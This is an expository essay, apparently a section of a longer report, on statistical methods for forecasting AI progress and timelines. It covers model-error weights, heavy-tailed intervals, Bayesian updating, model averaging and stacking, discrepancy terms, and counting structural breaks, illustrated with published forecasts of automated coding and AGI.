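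A forecaster who has no idea what *q* is can still report limits. Since *q* lies between zero and one, a weight of 20% on the model being wrong puts the chance of transformative AI by 2031 between 8% and 28%. That range is wide, but it excludes both the claim that it is almost impossible by then and the claim that it is likely.

### Wider intervals and heavier tails

Forecasters can avoid choosing *q* by keeping the model's central estimate and widening the range around it. Shlyakhter's data suggest widening it about 1.8-fold for physical measurements and 3.4-fold for projections.

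Suppose a model predicts a wait of 12 years for some capability, with a standard deviation of three years. Multiplying the standard deviation by 3.4 gives 10.2 years, and a bell curve that wide implies a 12% chance that the capability arrived before the forecast was made. Widening the range in ratios is better, because the wait can then be half or double the estimate but never negative. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.3, the chance of arrival within six years is 0.4%. Widening the range 1.8-fold on this logarithmic scale raises that chance to 7%, and widening it 3.4-fold raises it to 22%.

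A wider bell curve still makes extreme errors too rare. Statisticians often use Student's *t* distribution instead, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. Its shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, and the tails get heavier as that number falls. With two degrees of freedom, the share of errors larger than *x* times the stated uncertainty is

$$1 - \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+2}}$$

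The table compares this with Bailey's data from nuclear physics.

| Distribution | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | Almost zero |
| Bell curve, twice as wide | 32% | 13% | 1.2% | 0.00006% |
| Student's *t*, two degrees of freedom | 18% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% bell curve, 10% bell curve five times as wide | 11% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
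| Bailey's nuclear data | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The doubled bell curve predicts too many moderate errors and too few extreme ones, while the *t* distribution is close throughout. In the example of the 12-year wait, the *t* distribution raises the chance of arrival within six years from 0.4% to 6% without changing the central estimate. It also makes the average wait infinite, because it gives some probability to enormous delays. A forecaster who uses it should therefore report the median and percentiles.

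The fourth row of the table uses a catch-all weight. It gives the stated uncertainty a 90% chance of being right and puts the other 10% on a much wider distribution with the same centre. The combined distribution also has heavy tails, so a forecaster who uses a heavy-tailed distribution is in effect using a catch-all weight, without having to describe what happens if the model is wrong.

Both have the weakness of leaving the centre where it was. Yudkowsky recalls someone estimating in about 2006 that evolution had used some 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain, and concluding that human-level AI was far off. In the dialogue, Humbali suggests that forecasters should keep this estimate as their median and widen the range around it, since it might be wrong in either direction. Yudkowsky answers that the direction of the error was predictable, because blind evolution is an extremely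 wasteful way to design a mind and engineers were bound to find a way that needed less computation. Widening the range helps when a forecaster does not know which way the model is wrong, but a forecaster who knows the direction should move the centre.

### Learning from a surprise

Reserving some weight in advance also lets a forecaster learn from a surprise. Let *W* mean that the model is wrong and *E* be an event that the model made unlikely. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

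$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(E \mid W)\,P(W) + P(E \mid \neg W)\,P(\neg W)}$$

Suppose the forecaster starts with 10% on the model being wrong. The event has a 4% chance if the model is right, about the same as the AI Futures Model gave to the speed-up that METR estimated in November 2026. If the model is wrong, the event has a 30% chance. Then

$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.04 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.030}{0.066} \approx 45\%$$

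A single surprise takes the forecaster from fairly confident in the model to almost evenly split. A second independent surprise of the same strength would raise the probability that the model is wrong to 86%. A forecaster who had started at 1% would be at only 7% after the first surprise, and one who had started at zero would stay at zero however many surprises followed.

A successful prediction changes the probability that the model is wrong by less than a failed one does. If the event does not happen, that probability falls from 10% to 7.5%, and it takes six or seven such results to offset one surprise.

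The result again depends on a poorly known number, the chance of the event if the model is wrong. If that chance were 60% rather than 30%, the new weight would be 63%, and if it were 10%, the new weight would be 22%. If the event is equally likely whether the model is right or wrong, the forecaster learns nothing about the model from it. Measurement error also matters, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure well below its central estimate. If allowing for such error raised the chance of getting METR's result with a correct model from 4% to 8%, the new weight would be 29%.

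The 45% covers every way of being wrong, including a wrong number, so it does not tell the forecaster what to fix. It does change the forecast. With a 10% chance of the capability by some date if the model is right and 30% if it is wrong, the combined chance was 12% before the surprise and is 19% after it. (This assumes that the surprise changes neither forecast itself, which is rarely quite true.)

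Many forecasters revise their probabilities by judgement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) raises the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. By Bayes' rule, this change is correct if the new evidence is about 2.4 times as likely when automation happens by then as when it does not. The post's summary does not include this calculation, and the post describes its guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that further thought could easily change them.

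### Which way should ignorance move a date?

A forecast can be wrong in either direction, so uncertainty about it may mean that the danger is closer than it seemed. Cotra's model, for instance, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that most of the bad-faith critics of Cotra's forecast reasoned that because it could be wrong, the future is uncertain, and so there is nothing to worry about. He calls this mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

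#### Doubt about the growth rate

A forecaster's uncertainty can be symmetric about a model's input but asymmetric about the date the model predicts. Suppose twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute remain, and growth is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. The remaining growth would then take 24, 12 or 8 years, so the slow case is 12 years later than the middle one, while the fast case is only 4 years earlier.

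| Orders of magnitude per year | Years to gain twelve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 8 |

Suppose 12 orders of magnitude are still missing, and growth of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders a year is equally likely. The wait is then 24, 12 or 8 years, so slower growth adds 12 years while equally faster growth saves only four. The average wait is 14.7 years, although the average growth rate gives 12. This happens because the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate. Uncertainty about the size of the gap does not have this effect. At one order a year, a gap of 9, 12 or 15 orders takes 9, 12 or 15 years, which averages 12 if the three are equally likely.

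The median wait, however, is still 12 years, and the chance of arrival within ten years has risen from zero, for someone certain of the middle rate, to one in three. Doubt about the rate therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely, and gives the distribution a long late tail.

The AI Futures Project, which developed the AI Futures Model, describes a similar pattern in a reply to a reader. If progress looks slower than expected, forecasters may become less certain of the date, because the remaining probability spreads over more years. Compute and research staff also grow more slowly in those later years, which stretches the tail further.

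#### The forecasters' adjustments

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, while his own median was mid-2032. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. Doubt about growth rates could explain most of that 23-year shift, but the shift in the median needs another explanation.

Lifland gave two main reasons for adjusting the model's forecast, possible shortages of data and "unknown model limitations and mistakes". The second came from experience with his group's previous model, which had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone. His own intuitive forecast at the time was 2030. The group later found that mistakes had made that model's dates too early. The main mistake, he explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, was ignoring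 that software gets harder to improve. He made a smaller adjustment for the new model because the group had tested it better.

Lifland instead shortened his estimate of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, raising the probability from 43% to 60% that it would take under three years. He thought correcting the model's unknown mistakes would probably lengthen this estimate too, but he expected correcting the omissions he knew of to shorten it by more.

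Brendan Halstead made a similar adjustment in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of "other unknown unknowns, which should shift the median later". A forecaster would get the same 60% by assuming a 20% chance that the model is wrong and a 20% chance of the Automated Coder by 2030 in that case, or by assuming 50% for both. A reader cannot tell from the 60% alone which of these Halstead believed, or whether he thought in those terms at all.

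Halstead was more explicit about the stage after the Automated Coder. Real research has more steps than the model includes, and some of them may have to happen one after another. He therefore gave each simulation a 25% chance of requiring that stage to last at least six months. This builds the doubt into the simulation with a stated size and direction, which others can dispute.

Kokotajlo did not know which way to adjust. In December 2025, he felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model over this intuition. In August he moved his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier, because real events were keeping up fairly well with the *AI 2027* scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference between his and Kokotajlo's forecasts, apart from the parameters they chose, was "a pure vibes-level difference".

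#### Missing routes and missing requirements

Yudkowsky argues that forecasters who expect AI at a distant date should move that date earlier to allow for methods they don't know about. Knowledge mostly accumulates, and developers look for the method that takes the fewest resources, so over three decades they will probably find one that takes fewer than any a forecaster can describe today. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up, even though the new methods have not appeared. AI could come before the 2050s either because existing methods worked quickly or because they failed and researchers found better ones, and so far the first possibility looks right.

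AI arrives by whichever route is finished first, so a route missing from the model can only make the date earlier. A requirement missing from the model can only make it later, because a route isn't finished until everything it requires is ready. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of AI by 2031. If unknown routes have an independent 5% chance of success by then, the chance rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If instead the model's route requires something the forecaster overlooked, which has an independent 70% chance of being ready by then, the chance falls to 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%.

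Lifland's and Yudkowsky's views are partly compatible because they concern different time spans. Lifland was forecasting something about five years away, which leaves little time to invent a new route and plenty of chances for a delay. Yudkowsky was criticising a forecast with a median 30 years away. In a field that changes as fast as AI, routes missing from a model should matter more in longer-range forecasts.

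Yudkowsky also argues that a less confident forecast need not be a later one. Humbali argues that someone less confident would spread the probability over more years, which pushes the median into the future. But although this makes a forecaster less certain of any particular year, it also makes them more certain that human-level AI will not arrive soon. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast spread so widely that its median is 50,000 years away. That forecast gives about a 99% chance that human-level AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali considers overconfident.

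He acknowledges a difficulty with his position in the dialogue. If the biological comparison gives no information about the date, it is hard to see how he can know that the forecast based on it is too late. He answers that the comparison is uninformative, and that he gets an earlier date from his own view of AI, which does not depend on the comparison. He also says that he moves his dates slightly later because events seem to take longer than he expects.

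### How the adjustments have fared

Judged by the forecasters' later views, their adjustments in December 2025 were in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. By August, Lifland's median was January 2030, earlier than the late 2030 median he had before allowing for unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away now looks better than when he set it aside.

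Lifland's reason for adjusting the model's date has weakened too. In December 2025 he was glad to have forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, although his group's model gave December 2028. But in November 2026 he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The milestones differ a little, but the newer forecast implies that the old model's date was too late, even though mistakes had made it earlier than it would otherwise have been.

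This is weak evidence against adjusting towards later dates. No milestone has arrived, so the comparison is between older forecasts and newer ones by the same people. The misses also share one cause, the unexpectedly fast progress of 2026. If progress stalls in 2027, the later dates may look reasonable again.

Even a clear outcome would be only weak evidence about whether the model's 70% or Halstead's 60% was the better forecast. If the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030, that would favor the model's forecast by a ratio of seven to six. If it does not, that would favor Halstead's by four to three. It would typically take about a hundred independent forecasts to distinguish, with odds of ten to one, a forecaster who is right to say 60% from one who is right to say 70%.

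## Can several models together cover a mechanism that none of them contains?

Combining several models protects a forecaster against picking the wrong one, but not against a mechanism that all of them leave out, because averaging only divides weight among the mechanisms they include. Statisticians also use a discrepancy term to represent the gap between a model and reality without specifying its cause. This works well when forecasters can estimate the size of the gap from observations, but most forecasts of AI progress concern conditions that nobody has observed yet.

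### Averaging

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, and updates those weights as data arrive. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the forecast of a quantity Δ from data *y* as

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y \mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}$$

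Here *p*(*M<sub>k</sub>*) is the starting weight of model *k*, and *p*(*y* | *M<sub>k</sub>*) is the probability that model *k* gave to the observed data.

Suppose two models forecast whether some AI system will set a new record on a benchmark in a given month. Model A always gives a 30% chance and model B always gives 80%. Records come in half of all months, so both models are wrong. After ten months with five records, the probability of those results is 0.3<sup>5</sup> × 0.7<sup>5</sup> under A and 0.8<sup>5</sup> × 0.2<sup>5</sup> under B. The first is 3.9 times as large, so a forecaster who started with equal weights now gives A a weight of about 80%.

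| Months observed | Weight on A | Weight on B | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 100 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 30% |

The forecast starts close to the truth and gets worse as data come in. After a hundred months, the forecaster gives odds of 800,000 to one in favour of a model that is wrong by 20 percentage points.

This happens because the weights depend exponentially on the amount of data. With equal starting weights, each model's weight after *n* observations is proportional to

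$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}_k}$$

where KL<sub>*k*</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is 0.087 for A and 0.223 for B. Any difference between the two, however small, eventually puts nearly all the weight on the less bad model.

That is the right result if one of the models is true. Statisticians call a set that includes the true model M-closed. In an M-open problem, a true model exists but nobody can specify it, according to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016). For the friend who wondered how long a computer had been running, a list with both "battery" and "wall socket" was M-closed. Forecasting AI progress is M-open, since no forecaster believes any available model is complete.

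Averaging can also penalise a forecaster for admitting uncertainty about a parameter. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. Widening the standard deviation of the forecaster's initial range from 10 to 100 barely changes the model's predictions, but it cuts the model's weight in the average by a factor of about ten. A rival model with too narrow a range would gain that weight without predicting better.

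### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate, without asking which model is true. The forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability it gives to the missing one. The weights are the ones that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

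where *y*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the data without observation *i*, and the weights *w<sub>k</sub>* are not negative and add up to one. For the two benchmark models, stacking gives 60% to A and 40% to B. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%, which is exactly right, and more data will not spoil it.

Stacking succeeds here because the true rate lies between the two models' forecasts. If records came in 90% of months, stacking's best forecast would be 80%, with all the weight on B.

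A weighted mixture of models can also fail when each model contains part of the truth. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out that such a mixture cannot reproduce data that arise in some other way, for instance when two effects add together. For example, one model might have training compute growing fivefold a year while algorithms stand still, and another might have algorithms improving threefold a year while compute stands still. If both happen, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Whatever the weights, a mixture of the two models gives some probability to fivefold and threefold growth but none to 15-fold growth, because it treats the two mechanisms as alternatives when they act together. Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes the separate ones as special cases, but they acknowledge that this can take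 a lot of work.

Stacking also has to be fitted to outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Forecasters could use yearly benchmark scores instead, but held-out data can only test a mechanism that was already at work when the data were collected. Scores from before 2025 could therefore hardly distinguish a model that includes AI's effect on AI research from one that leaves it out.

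In practice, forecasters choose the weights by judgement. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used three methods to set the compute needed for an Automated Coder, and each forecaster chose their own weights for the methods.

### When models agree

The three methods gave similar dates, which somewhat reassured the forecasters. The more error the methods shared, the less reassuring that agreement should have been.

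Suppose each method's date is wrong by the sum of two independent errors, one that all the methods share, with standard deviation *s*, and one of its own, with standard deviation *u*. The correlation between any two methods' errors is then

$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2+u^2}$$

and the average of *m* methods is as accurate as the average of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For three methods, the formula gives these values.

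| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent methods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 |

Suppose the error that all the methods share is typically four years, and each method's own error is typically two. The correlation between any two methods' errors is then 0.8. One method is typically wrong by 4.5 years, and the average of three by 4.2. If the errors were independent, the average would typically be wrong by only 2.6 years. Adding more methods with the same shared error cannot bring the average's typical error below four years.

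The forecaster sees only how far the methods differ, which depends entirely on each method's own error, *u*. If three dates fall within a few months of each other, *u* is probably small, but the forecaster still can't tell how large the shared error, *s*, is. If the shared error is four years and each method's own error is only six months, the correlation between the methods' errors is above 0.98. For a given shared error, closer agreement means that the methods are less independent. Kelvin took comfort from this kind of agreement between his estimates of the ages of the Sun and the Earth.

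The agreement in August was still modest evidence that the estimate of the compute needed was reasonable, because time horizons, revenue and coding uplift have different weaknesses as measures of AI's progress towards automated coding. But all three methods shared the part of the model that was wrong, so their agreement could not have helped the forecasters anticipate the speed-up that METR reported in November, which Lifland and colleagues called "very unexpected".

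Sometimes a forecaster can identify the shared assumption. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He used several standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. Every estimate exceeded a doubling from coding agents alone, but every one depended on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and all the estimates fall. Kwa states this assumption and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

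Expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues think this consistent shift across independent methods strengthens the evidence for earlier dates, although they say all the methods have significant limitations. The methods are probably less independent than this argument assumes, because people who bet on prediction markets can read the compute-based forecasts, and everyone sees the same new AI systems. A shift in all three shows that the evidence impressed many people, which is weaker support than three separate measurements would give.

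#### Climate models

Climate scientists have long studied the errors that models share. Research centres run dozens of climate models and often average the results, but many of the models share code, and most simplify clouds and other small-scale processes in similar ways. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

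Some errors appear in nearly all climate models. For several generations, most have produced too much rain just south of the equator in the Pacific. Averaging the models cannot remove an error like this, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Scientists know about it because they can compare the models with measured rainfall.

Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to face hostile scrutiny comparable to what climate models face. This would help with assumptions that critics can identify. But climate scientists have found many of the errors their models share by comparing the models with a century or more of observations, and AI forecasters have only a few years of relevant data.

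### A term for whatever is missing

When people fit a model to data, they usually treat every mismatch as random noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a term for the model's own inadequacy:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is an observation under conditions *x<sub>i</sub>*, η is the model, θ is its parameters and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the noise. The discrepancy δ is the gap between the model and reality that remains even with the true parameters. Unlike noise, it is a systematic function of the conditions, so measuring it at one point helps estimate it at nearby points. One of Kennedy and O'Hagan's examples used data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

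#### The simple machine

An example from Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) shows what happens when a forecaster leaves δ out. A machine turns effort *x* into work. In the model, the work is β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction wastes some of the effort, so the real output is

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the estimates of β from fitting the model without δ to noisy data for efforts between 0.1 and 4.

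| Number of observations | Estimate of β | Stated standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | Infinite |

The estimate never approaches 0.65, but its stated uncertainty shrinks to zero. The model omits friction, so the work lost to friction can only appear as a lower estimate of the machine's efficiency.

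With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, but 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. When the best estimate of a supposedly constant parameter depends on where the data come from, the form of the model is probably wrong. Gundlach and colleagues found the same warning sign in AI, where the transformer's advantage over older networks rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a harder target.

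#### What adding the term achieves

To include δ, the forecaster has to say in advance what kinds of gap are plausible. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. In the usual version, the curves are smooth and average out to zero, so the model is as likely to be too high as too low. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives two reasons for this choice, which are that smooth curves suit smooth functions and that the calculations require fairly little computation, but neither is evidence about how models go wrong.

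For the simple machine, adding δ makes the range for β much wider, and more data no longer make it misleadingly narrow. In O'Hagan's results, the estimate of β still misses the true value, but predictions within the range of the data improve. At an effort of 1.5, they are accurate and get better with more observations, because the missing work can be measured there, whatever its cause. At an effort of 6, the prediction is still acceptable, but more observations between 0 and 4 do not improve it, and predictions get worse further out.

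More data cannot separate β from δ because any value of β fits perfectly with a suitable discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine actually does 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 gives 1.30 units, so δ must be −0.12, while an efficiency of 0.5 gives 1.00, so δ must be +0.18. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) therefore warns against giving the fitted parameters a physical meaning when the model has a discrepancy.

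A wider range can still be an improvement. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) gives an example in which adding a discrepancy term to a simple model widens its interval for the strength of gravity, and the wider interval includes the true value.

To do better, the forecaster needs to know something about what is missing. Friction has no effect when the machine is at rest and wastes more work as effort increases, so O'Hagan required δ to start at zero and become increasingly negative. This should bring the estimate of β closer to the truth. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, proposed a method that does not require a full Bayesian analysis and proved that it can identify the parameters. But the user has to fix the average size of the gap in advance, and Li and Xiong show that the method fails otherwise. For a falling ball,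 they chose a positive value because they knew about air resistance.

### Discrepancy between compute and capability

In an AI forecast, η could be a formula that predicts a capability score from effective compute, and δ the difference between the measured score and the formula's prediction. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on METR's findings, Anthropic's capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year. If Anthropic's effective compute grew at that rate, a simple formula that fits the earlier period is 15 points per order of magnitude.

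If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, the formula predicts a gain of 15 points in the year to October 2026, and δ accounts for the other 14. But the data fit equally well if δ is zero and effective compute grew by 1.9 orders of magnitude. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so if δ is zero, algorithms must have improved much faster. Independent measurements would not easily show which explanation is right, because almost any unexplained gain in capability can count as algorithmic progress, just as any loss in the simple machine can count as low efficiency.

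A forecaster predicting the score only a month or two ahead doesn't need to choose, because the recent gap is a good guide to the gap in the near future. Over longer periods, the forecast depends on how δ behaves after the data end. The table gives the total gain between October 2025 and October 2028 if the formula continues to hold and effective compute keeps growing by one order of magnitude a year.

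| What happens to δ after October 2026 | Total gain over three years |
|---|---|
| It returns to zero | 45 points |
| It stays at 14 points | 59 points |
| It keeps growing by 14 points a year | 87 points |

All three possibilities fit the observations up to October 2026. The usual Gaussian process gives the first as its central forecast far from the data, because its curves drift back to their average of zero. This effectively assumes that whatever sped up progress will go away. If the typical size of δ is 14 points, the 95% interval around that forecast runs from about 18 to 72 points. The interval leaves out the case in which the acceleration continues, but includes cases in which the score falls below the 29 points already gained. O'Hagan warns that even wide intervals like this can be too narrow.

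Knowing the cause would help a forecaster choose between the rows. A one-off improvement in training would keep δ at 14 points, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up research would make δ grow. But a forecaster who knows this much could put the mechanism into the model directly.

Forecasters of AI progress do not even know whether δ should be positive or negative. Friction can only reduce a machine's output, but the processes missing from an AI forecast can raise or lower capability. In 2024, reasoning models raised capability by more than their training compute would suggest, so δ was positive. If developers run short of useful training data, forecasts based on training compute could start to overestimate capability, making δ negative.

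## Can past breaks in trend predict future ones?

Past breaks give a forecaster a rough idea of how likely another one is, without any theory of what will cause it. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a trend. On one count, AI progress has had two since 2010, which implies about an even chance of another within five years, but other reasonable counts give chances from 13% to 61%. Economists, who have more experience with breaks, rarely predict them, but they have learned to recover quickly by adjusting each new forecast by the latest forecast's error. This adjustment makes forecasts worse when there has been no break.

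### A constant rate

The simplest model assumes that a break is equally likely in every year. If breaks come at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in *h* years is *e*<sup>−λ*h*</sup>. The forecaster doesn't know λ and so gives it a probability distribution, usually a gamma distribution. This has a shape and a rate, which act like a number of events and a length of time. The updating rule, as CRAN's *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate* explains, is to add the number of events to the shape and the years of observation to the rate. A weak prior with shape 0.5 and rate zero amounts to having seen half a break in no time at all. After *k* breaks in *T* years, averaging over λ gives

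$$P(\text{at least one break in } h \text{ years}) = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{k+0.5}$$

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts two "kinks" in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Two breaks in 16 years imply a 49% chance of at least one more in the next five years. If the faster progress that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 is a third break, the chance rises to 61%.

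Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% interval for λ runs from one break every 28 years to one every three years. The 49% also depends on the prior. It would fall to 42% with a shape of 0 instead of 0.5, and rise to 56% with a shape of 1.

### What counts as a break?

The choice of what to count matters more than the prior.

| What the forecaster counts | Breaks | Years | Chance of another within five years |
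|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's two and the 2026 acceleration, since 2010 | 3 | 16 | 61% |
| Time horizons only, since 2019 | 1 | 7 | 55% |
| Alexander's two, since 2010 | 2 | 16 | 49% |
| Only the 2024 break, since 2010 | 1 | 16 | 33% |
| Alexander's two, since AI research began in 1956 | 2 | 70 | 16% |
| None, because progress since 2010 accelerated smoothly | 0 | 16 | 13% |

If a forecaster starts the record at a break and counts that break, the estimated rate is too high, because the break determined the starting date. Leaving out the 2010 break lowers the chance from 49% to 33%. Starting in 1956 avoids this problem but assumes that somebody would have noticed any earlier breaks.

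Even the 2024 break is open to dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from 38 benchmarks on a single scale and looks for a change of slope. The best models improved by 0.352 units per year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The paper's threshold for an acceleration was a factor of two, so this change narrowly missed it. In tests on simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who initially gave a real acceleration even odds, and who assumes the method detects every real one, should be only 72% sure that an acceleration it detects is real.

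Other measures give different sizes and dates for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024 on Epoch's capabilities index and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. Both measures depend on benchmarks, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement flaw might explain why both show an acceleration.

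There may not have been a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability and found acceleration in three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. If one of those curves is right, the growth rate has been rising all along, and there is no break for the formula to count.

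There may have been more breaks than Alexander lists. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, finds another change of trend at GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. A single line explained 85% of the variation in its main score, and two lines explained 95%. The change could be an early sign of the 2026 acceleration or a separate event. Anyone who examines enough measures will find more breaks, and many of them will not matter to a given forecast.

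### Size and direction

To adjust a forecast for future breaks, a forecaster needs to estimate how large the next one might be and which way it might go, as well as count past breaks. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) develops a full Bayesian method that uses the size and duration of past breaks to allow for new ones during the forecast period.

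In a cruder version, a break halfway through the next five years either doubles or halves the pace of AI progress. Those five years would bring the equivalent of 7.5 years of progress at today's pace if the pace doubles, 3.75 if it halves, and 5 if there is no break.

A forecaster with almost no data can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the direction of the next break. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule gives the next trial a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Both of Alexander's breaks were accelerations, so the next one has a 3/4 chance of being an acceleration too. If we ignore the possibility of several breaks, the forecast is a 51% chance of 5 years' worth of progress, a 37% chance of 7.5 and a 12% chance of 3.75. The average is 5.8 years' worth, compared with 5.3 if accelerations and slowdowns were equally likely.

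Alexander's list may leave out slowdowns. Sales of AI computing power, for example, have grown more slowly since 2024. If that counts as a break, the chance that the next one is an acceleration falls to 3/5. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons in February and predicted that progress would soon level off. METR's November estimate counts against that prediction, but two or three accelerations in a row are poor evidence that a slowdown won't come next.

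### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The same kind of reasoning can give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it had not yet produced AGI.

If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the year after 64 failures, and about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a form of the rule that does not depend on the unit of time.

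Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible starting probability. In his framework, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

where 1/*N* is the chance of success on the first trial, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* sets how slowly failures lower the estimate. He used *v* = 1 and, after considering how long other ambitious technologies had taken, settled on *N* = 300, with 100 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The 64 years of failure then reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. The chance of AGI by 2036 comes to 4%.

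Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or in computing power. Both were growing fast, so more trials would occur before 2036, and the chance of AGI by then rose to 8% for research effort and 15% for compute. He gave each of the three versions a 30% weight and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. After adjusting those weights for the failures so far, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with low and high cases of 1% and 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

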